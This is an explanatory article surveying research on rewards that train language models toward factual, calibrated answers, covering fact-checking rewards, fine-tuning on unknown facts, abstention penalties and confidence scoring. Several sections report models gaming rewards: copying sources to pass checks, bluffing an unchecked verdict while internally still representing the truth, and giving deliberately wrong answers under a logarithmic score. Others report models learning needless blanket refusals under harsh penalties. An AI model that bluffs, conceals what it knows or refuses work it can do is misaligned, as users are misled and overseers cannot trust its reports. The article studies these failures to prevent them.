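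They propose using the checker's verdicts on the model's reasoning instead. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, and the model learns to mark steps as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3 8B's score from 65.6 to 69.1 and Llama's from 61.5 to 71.8. The marks influence the answer, since the model wrote longer answers when the researchers changed "unreliable" marks to "reliable" and shorter ones when they did the reverse.

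### Paying for what an answer should contain

A checklist of points to cover can show what an answer is missing, unlike a count of claims or a general preference for one answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist, which it calls a rubric, for each question. Two AI models independently listed the points that a good answer must or may include, and a third merged the lists. The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. If the answer covers all of them, optional points can add up to 0.2 more.

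Their preferred reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W. G is 1 only if the checker marks every factual sentence as supported, and W is again a judge's preference for the answer over the starting model's. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
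| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone made answers more cautious and less detailed. In early runs with a DeepSeek model, answers became so short within a few training steps that Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Only the combined reward improved on the original model in both support and the out-of-domain tests for both model families, although it improved support much less than rewarding support alone did.

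The combined reward still gives support priority over completeness. A fully supported answer gets at least 0.5, while an answer with one unsupported sentence gets at most 0.5, however complete it is. Completeness matters most when every answer in a group contains an unsupported sentence. The support-only reward is then 0 for all of them, which gives GRPO no training signal, but the combined reward is higher for the more complete answers.

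The checklist could not give the model knowledge it lacked. When Qwen3 4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of them were fully supported before training, and none were after training with the combined reward. The improvement came mainly from questions that included a document to draw on.

A model that is given a document can also pass the check by copying from it. A copied sentence passes whether or not the model would have believed it without the document. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models exploit rewards for source-supported answers by copying, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

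### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Many reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are trained with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, usually in mathematics or programming. Several studies found that these models hallucinate more than their non-reasoning counterparts. On the six test sets above, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured an average precision of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports the same pattern on three other tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, R1 was truthful 45.2% of the time and V3 53.0%.

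OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an exception to the pattern, since it did better than GPT-4o on all three tests in the same results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributes the extra errors to incomplete training, meaning reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning alone, and reports that combining the two is effective. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calls it an open question whether reasoning models with complete training are more prone to hallucination.

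Longer reasoning when answering does not seem to be the main reason that reasoning models hallucinate more. *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about things that do not exist, found more hallucination in reasoning models but no increase with a larger reasoning budget. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and with it set to high.

Li and Ng offer three explanations based on how the reward works. First, a model that rarely finds the right answer gets no signal most of the time and an occasional large one. If it succeeds with probability p, the signal's typical fluctuation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average, or about 10 times when p is 1%. Second, the model has to keep trying varied outputs, many of them false, to find the rare correct answers. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets 0, so nothing pushes it to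 change. These arguments explain why learning from final answers can be slow or get stuck, but they do not establish that it makes a model less truthful than before. More direct evidence comes from 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, where most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning.

Their remedy is to reward the reasoning steps as well. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence for the question and gives +1 if the evidence implies the sentence, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 for a correct final answer. For example, a correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted gets 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25.

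The method also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences within an answer. Training makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if the answer scores above its group's average, and makes a supported sentence more likely even if the answer is poor.

Qwen2.5 7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. It also did better than versions trained without the sentence-level adjustment. HaluEval asks the model to pick the correct one of two answers, so that result shows that the model got better at recognizing errors, but it is weaker evidence about what the model writes unprompted. The sentence-level rewards work only on questions that come with evidence. Li and Ng had 2,000 of these, built from Wikipedia, and used ordinary reinforcement learning for the other 8,000 training questions,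 which were mathematics problems.

### Claims the checker gets wrong or cannot find

Training can teach a model its checker's errors. If web pages repeat a misconception, a checker that relies on them will pass it, and training will reward it. Testing with the same kind of checker then hides the problem, because the false claims pass again. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing to reduce this risk, but both checkers relied on Google Search and the VeriScore method. They did not have people check the results, citing the cost of $4 an answer.

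A checker can also fail without anyone noticing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examined KnowRL, another fact-checking reward, and found that its factuality term carried no signal on free-form questions because it looked up Wikipedia pages by title and these questions didn't come with one.

Claims that no source covers pose a different problem, because VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 176 of them. Of the other 144, which count as unsupported, the results contradicted only 9 and were inconclusive for 135. In a separate set of answers by GPT-4o, the scorer marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result contradicted the claim,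 but none mentioned both the tigers and the era.

A VeriScore reward penalises all 144 claims, so it discourages claims that are true but obscure as well as invented ones. The binary reward penalises only the 9, so a model can invent details about an obscure person as long as no retrieved page contradicts them. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping training questions with fewer than three retrieved documents. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the obscure subjects that a model is most likely to invent details about.

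Another reward tested was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. Training with this reward led the model to make true but less relevant statements, and its helpfulness score fell. None of these rewards can distinguish a true claim that the documents don't mention from a made-up claim that the checker can't detect, because the checker has no evidence about either.

### The same penalty for a mistake and a lie

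A fact-checking reward depends only on the answer and the checker's verdicts, so, like any truth label, it doesn't measure whether the model believes its answer. A sincere mistake and a lie get the same penalty, and a true statement that the model disbelieves gets the full reward.

The reward can still discourage some lies, because a false statement is likely to earn less reward where the model expects the checker to find the truth. It doesn't discourage lies where the model has knowledge that the sources lack, or where it reports on its own work, since no web page records whether, for example, it ran a test it claims to have run.

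Omission is harder to judge. After training with the binary reward, Qwen3 8B answered about 18% of the PopQA questions correctly when it could abstain and 20.6% when it had to guess, so it withheld some correct answers when it could abstain. This could be honest caution or concealment, depending on how confident the model was in those answers, which the accuracy figures do not measure.

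## How correct labels can teach a model to guess

Truth labels can produce hallucinations even when every label is correct. One cause is imitation, since a model learns to make assertions without grounds when it trains on true answers it has no grounds for. The other is how abstention is scored, since guessing is always the better policy if "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

### Imitating answers the model does not know

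In a 2023 talk, John Schulman described how fine-tuning on correct answers can teach a model to guess. Schulman cofounded OpenAI and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke notes in an interview for UC Berkeley. The Decoder, a technology news site, recounts his example of a fine-tuning question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The target answer "Solo" teaches the model to report what it knows if it read about the film in pre-training, but to produce a plausible title if it did not. The people who write the training answers usually can't tell which of the two they are teaching. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already argued more generally that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates people who know more than it does and underconfident when it imitates people who know less.

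Suppose a supervised fine-tuning set asks for the birthdays of people the model has never read about. No pattern links the names to the dates, so for a new name the model does best by spreading its probability over the possible dates. "I don't know" is never the target, so training makes it less likely.

Pre-training is also imitation, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it produces errors even if the training text contains none. They expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once. Fine-tuning therefore starts with a model that already guesses, and can reduce or increase the guessing.

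### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested Schulman's argument on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first estimated which facts the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

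| Category | How the model answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer is always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples are ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | It is never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown questions in each set. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

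The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen. The results fit a simple formula, in which each share is a percentage of the training set divided by 100:

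test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In that experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

The training also made the model less accurate on facts it had known well. A version trained only on Unknown questions answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its peak and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy fell on other kinds of question too. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming company founders, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of answering without grounds. The study used one model and short questions, and counted any drop in accuracy as hallucination.

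Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all test questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. After 50 passes through the training data, this version was still as accurate on the questions it answered, unlike the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

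### Unfamiliar questions get borrowed answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a model can't answer a question, it gives the kind of answer that was paired with the unfamiliar examples in its training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each, whatever the right answer was.

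The same mechanism can teach abstention. When Kang and colleagues attached "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples in a trivia dataset, the model gave that answer more often on less familiar test questions. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to random examples, how often the model abstained did not depend on familiarity. The "I don't know" answers therefore have to match what the model being trained doesn't know, so a dataset written for one model may be wrong for another.

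A reward model can also learn to guess. Kang and colleagues trained one on answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, scored +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The reward model had no way to recognise many of the true facts, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly, whether true or false. They trained a second reward model on answers by Llama 2 7B, the model from which both reward models were built. Its unfamiliar examples were mostly false, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

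Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for the other reward model and 47% for supervised fine-tuning. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. Both reward models used the same kind of labels, and the difference came from whether the reward model could identify the facts those labels marked true.

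### Keeping training answers within the model's knowledge

*FLAME* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to general-purpose assistants. For factual questions, it replaces the human-written training answer with one that the pre-trained model wrote itself, on the assumption that such an answer stays within the model's knowledge. It then uses direct preference optimisation to favour factual answers, because ordinary rewards tend to favour long and detailed ones. Gekhman and colleagues report that, in this work, fine-tuning the model on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made it less factual than fine-tuning it on its own unaided answers.

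Recent tests on newer models support the diagnosis more than this remedy. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of preparing 3,468 training conversations for Qwen 3 4B. Their preferred method, Recall Rewrite, splits each human-written answer into claims and asks the pre-trained model five questions about each claim, twice each. It keeps a claim if the model's answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on at most two. This kept 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. The table shows how the resulting models did when asked for 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and calculated from the other columns.

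| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Written by the model (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Written by the model, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Human-written, minus claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Human-written, minus claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

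FLAME brought no gain, perhaps because training a model on its own answers reinforces the falsehoods in them. Removing improbable claims, a method from earlier work, cut unsupported claims by about a third with almost no loss of supported ones. Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by more than three quarters but also lost half the supported ones, largely because the model refused to write half the biographies. Nearly all the refusals were for people the ordinary model hallucinated about, although on another test the model also refused some well-known subjects. Alibaba's own fully trained version of Qwen 3 4B refused almost as many biographies (243) but made 6,100 supported claims, so losing this much detail is probably avoidable.

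Becker and colleagues also reproduced the effect on hallucination by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data. It is less clear why the effect occurs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely to produce the names in them, even in irrelevant contexts. That is closer to overusing new knowledge than to a habit of guessing, though both may occur.

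### What "I don't know" must earn

Reinforcement learning avoids one part of the imitation problem, since the model tries its own answers instead of copying someone else's. But the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else still favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining.

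Common tests give developers little reason to change this reward. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training on such rewards often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers in other subjects. They also reward the model for accurate numerical confidence.

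A penalty for wrong answers can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. A model that believes its answer with probability c expects c − (1 − c)L from giving it. This is above 0 when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

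Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a one-in-five chance of being right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser scores 68 on average and the abstainer scores 60. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the guesser's average score falls to 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, while the abstainer still scores 60.

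The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. One model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one threshold will answer too often or too rarely for another.

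*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Its truthfulness score, like Anthropic's net score, subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In one comparison, this training cut hallucinations from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the truthfulness score from 5.3% to 37.2%. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more accurate but much more likely to hallucinate.

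Kang and colleagues had isolated the effect of the reward for abstaining. They gave the model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, it abstained more often instead. The formula gives a threshold of 0.6 for the second case.

### When the checker can confirm only one answer

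These penalties require a checker that can mark every answer right or wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when the checker can confirm only one of the two verdicts. In their main example, a model is asked whether a short program is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no finite number of tests can prove the answer "correct". A reward that accepts "correct" whenever the tests find no error will also accept it for some faulty programs. The experiment simulates those cases by accepting "correct" for every program.

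Three numbers describe the choice on a buggy program:

- b is the reward for the unchecked verdict, "correct". On a buggy program this verdict is a bluff, and it always earns b.
- r is the reward for "buggy" with an input that the checker accepts.
- p is the share of the model's attempts at such an input that succeed, measured before reinforcement learning.

An honest attempt earns pr on average, so it does better than the bluff when pr is greater than b, or

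pr/b > 1

One of the models, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had a p of 0.735. With b set at 0.3, r has to exceed 0.41 for an attempt to earn more on average than a bluff. At r = 0.51, an attempt earns 0.375 on average, 1.25 times what a bluff earns. Training discourages bluffing only when attempts earn more on average. In a group of eight answers with two bluffs and six attempts, for example, a bluff's expected advantage is ¾(b − pr), which is negative only if pr is greater than b.

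Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition in seven settings. Two used programs, and four used logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language, in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In the puzzles, "it follows" earned b even without a valid proof, while "it does not follow" earned r only with a complete list of what does follow. In two of these four settings, the model had first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists, which raised p. The seventh setting used school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the answer that needed no check. A run "survived" if the model still gave the honest verdict (in mathematics, an attempted answer) in at least 60% of cases at the end, and "collapsed" if it did so in at most 20%.

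| Setting | p | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step puzzles, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step puzzles, extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
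| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants. However, many of the figures are based on a single run, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters.

### Why the threshold moves during training

Some runs survived below 1 because the model got better at the task. Each accepted attempt makes successful attempts more likely, so p rises. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the bluffs, which crowd out attempts. If the attempts disappear, p can no longer rise.

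To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer increased it. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, all four runs with the checker survived, at 68–85% honest, and all four with the lottery collapsed. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. The margin was narrow, and at 0.93 only one of two runs survived. Before running the three-step puzzles at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run had at most a 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three survived.

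Runs slightly above 1 had the opposite trouble, an early fall in honesty. The cause is the programs that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right verdict, and training on them makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. With this pull included, a training step increases honesty when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward programs the model is still undecided about, and κ is the pull from correct programs relative to the push from buggy ones. For programs, κ is the product of two measured quantities. The first is how undecided the model is about correct programs compared with buggy ones (1.04 for the Qwen coder). The second is how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program (0.89). Their product is about 0.92, so honesty should rise from the first step only at a ratio of about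 1.9, or 2.1 in terms of the plain success rate p.

κ shrinks as the model settles its verdicts on correct programs, and the basic condition then takes over. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% in 30 steps, then climbed to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the reward had failed.

### The ceiling on rewards for honesty

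If the reward for "buggy" is too high, the opposite happens, and training on buggy programs makes the model say "buggy" about correct ones. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that this happens above a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. The table gives results at the end of training.

| Ratio | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
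|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found nearly all the bugs but also reported bugs in about half the correct programs. The average of the two columns for each model shows that their judgement improved little. The Qwen coder went from 73% before training to 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi went from 69.5% to 72% and back to 69.5%. The rewards mostly changed which verdict the models preferred. The highest ratio would have looked best if only the bugs they found had been counted.

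Removing the correct programs from training does not solve the problem. It eliminated the early fall in honesty at a ratio of 1.25, but after 30 steps the Qwen coder classified every program as buggy.

A better approach is to reward honest verdicts generously at first and then cut the reward. The generous phase raises the success rate and lets κ shrink, so the model can then stay honest at a lower ratio. The reward can be cut once the current success rate times r/b, at the new rewards, exceeds 1. On the two-step puzzles, 100 steps at a ratio of 3 followed by 100 at 0.95 kept the model 89–99% honest after the cut, while models trained at 0.95 throughout fell to 6–48% before recovering. On the three-step puzzles, a model first trained on checked answers alone ended 78–82% honest at a reward that left the original model at 20–47%.

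### What the model still represents after it starts bluffing

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell true from false, or might only have stopped reporting the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the two-step model's activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. In the ten collapsed runs, the model had almost entirely stopped answering that a conclusion did not follow. The probe still ranked puzzles whose conclusion followed above those whose conclusion did not, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99, so the distinction remained in the model's activations.

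This is good evidence of concealment rather than ignorance, but the probe's scores for puzzles whose conclusions did not follow had risen. At its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of these puzzles as valid, in agreement with the model's false answers. A developer who relied on the probe's labels rather than its ranking would have missed most of the bluffing. The probe also shows only that the information is present, and the researchers did not test whether the model still uses it.

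### Why rewarding abstention can produce needless refusals

Answering "I don't know" also earns a guaranteed reward without a check. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error create the same choice as rewards of 1 + L, L and 0, because adding L to every reward doesn't change how the options compare. Abstaining then corresponds to the bluff, with b = L and r = 1 + L. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes L < p/(1 − p), which is the confidence formula with the model's overall success rate in place of its confidence in one answer.

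A harsh penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain even on questions it reliably gets right. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 70.1% of the school mathematics problems correctly, so answering every problem would earn less on average than abstaining if the penalty exceeded 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At four times that penalty, a model that treated each problem separately would still answer when it was more than about 90% confident. Yet the model abstained on at least 99% of the test problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering earned less than abstaining on average, and the abstaining it learned on hard problems carried over to easy ones. Once the model had stopped answering, every response in a group earned the same reward, so further training did not push it to start again.

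A milder penalty worked much better. At 1.25 times the limit, the model answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy soon rose enough to make answering worthwhile. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on only 1% of the rest.

Bottman and Oblomkov cite similar failures in other work. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models abstained too often only temporarily under one penalty, but came to abstain on every question under a harsher one. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe KARL, a method by Gao and colleagues that separates exploration from learning when to abstain, because fixed rewards for the three outcomes had led models to start abstaining early and keep doing so.

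The training algorithm can also change the effect of the penalty a developer sets for wrong answers. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" seven times out of eight and attempts an answer once. With the division, the attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 if it is correct and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. In such a group, the effective confidence threshold for attempting an answer is 0.5, whatever threshold the developer chose.

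## Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

An abstention reward trains a model to answer only when its confidence is above a fixed threshold, so users can't tell an answer with 76% confidence from one with 99% if both are above it. If the model states a probability, each user can choose their own threshold. A doctor might act only on answers above 95%, while someone stuck on a crossword might try one at 40%. Proper scoring rules can train a model to state these probabilities honestly.

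### A reward for an answer and a probability

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and a checker compares the answer with an answer key. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

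p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Suppose p is 0.6. Stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20. Stating 0.2, which is too low by the same amount, also earns 0.20.

An honest report therefore earns p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, reporting an honest confidence earns 0.36 for Canberra, 0.09 for Sydney and 0.01 for Melbourne. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, so the model never gains by giving one.

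### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. For a stated confidence q, the reward is ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, so the rule also rewards honest probabilities for any given answer. But when the model chooses the answer too, it can sometimes get a higher reward by giving one it knows is wrong, even if correctness adds a reward of 1. Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.5 chance of being right. Reporting that confidence honestly gives an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. If the model instead names a fruit as the capital of Australia and states a confidence of 0, its reward is ln 1, or 0, which is higher.

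The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize uncertainty by different amounts. Under the Brier score, an honest report loses p(1 − p) on average, which is never more than the p it can expect to gain from the correctness term. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 0.69 on average at p = 0.5, more than the 0.5 it can expect to gain. With the logarithmic score, giving up has a higher expected reward than an honest report whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

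### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant ones, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

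| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

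A model trained on correctness alone gave confidence scores that were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also halved the error on unfamiliar tests, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points, which is too much for the scores to be taken literally.

A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy on mathematics, against 72.9% for the correctness reward, and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Briefly fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR lowered the error further to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

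RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by removing the analysis from the RLCR model, which raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, and adding it to the ordinary model, which lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR did not improve the model's accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model still answered 38% of questions incorrectly. It reduces hallucination in the sense that the model gives fewer wrong answers with high confidence, so a user who ignores the stated confidence gets no benefit. The confidences are also not fully coherent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one question over repeated attempts, their confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

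### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can still use the logarithmic score if the model cannot gain by changing its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer a trivia question, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the next step, in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Their reward is the logarithmic score without a correctness term, and they keep confidences slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite.

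On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On QAMPARI, where each question has several answers, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08. On TriviaQA, a probe trained on the model's activations was about as well calibrated, with an error of 0.02, but had a lower AUROC of 0.82.

The model trained on trivia also gave better confidence ratings on medical exam questions, where its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, calibration error hardly changed (0.28 before, 0.29 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. This means the ratings on those questions distinguished right answers from wrong ones better but didn't match the actual success rate more closely.

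This method suits a developer who is satisfied with the model's answers and wants to know which ones to trust, while a developer who is still training the model to reason would do better with RLCR.

### A comparison of reward functions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested what happens when a model trains on answers and confidence together under a reward that it can game. They state three conditions for a reward that it cannot:

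- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right.
- With honest confidence, an answer that is more likely to be right earns more.

The logarithmic score with a correctness term fails the last condition, and so does RLCR's reward if the developer doubles the Brier penalty. The expected reward for an honest report is then p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with several rewards. The DeepMath column covers the easiest third of the reported difficulty levels, and the last three columns cover a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random.

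| Reward | If right | If wrong | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
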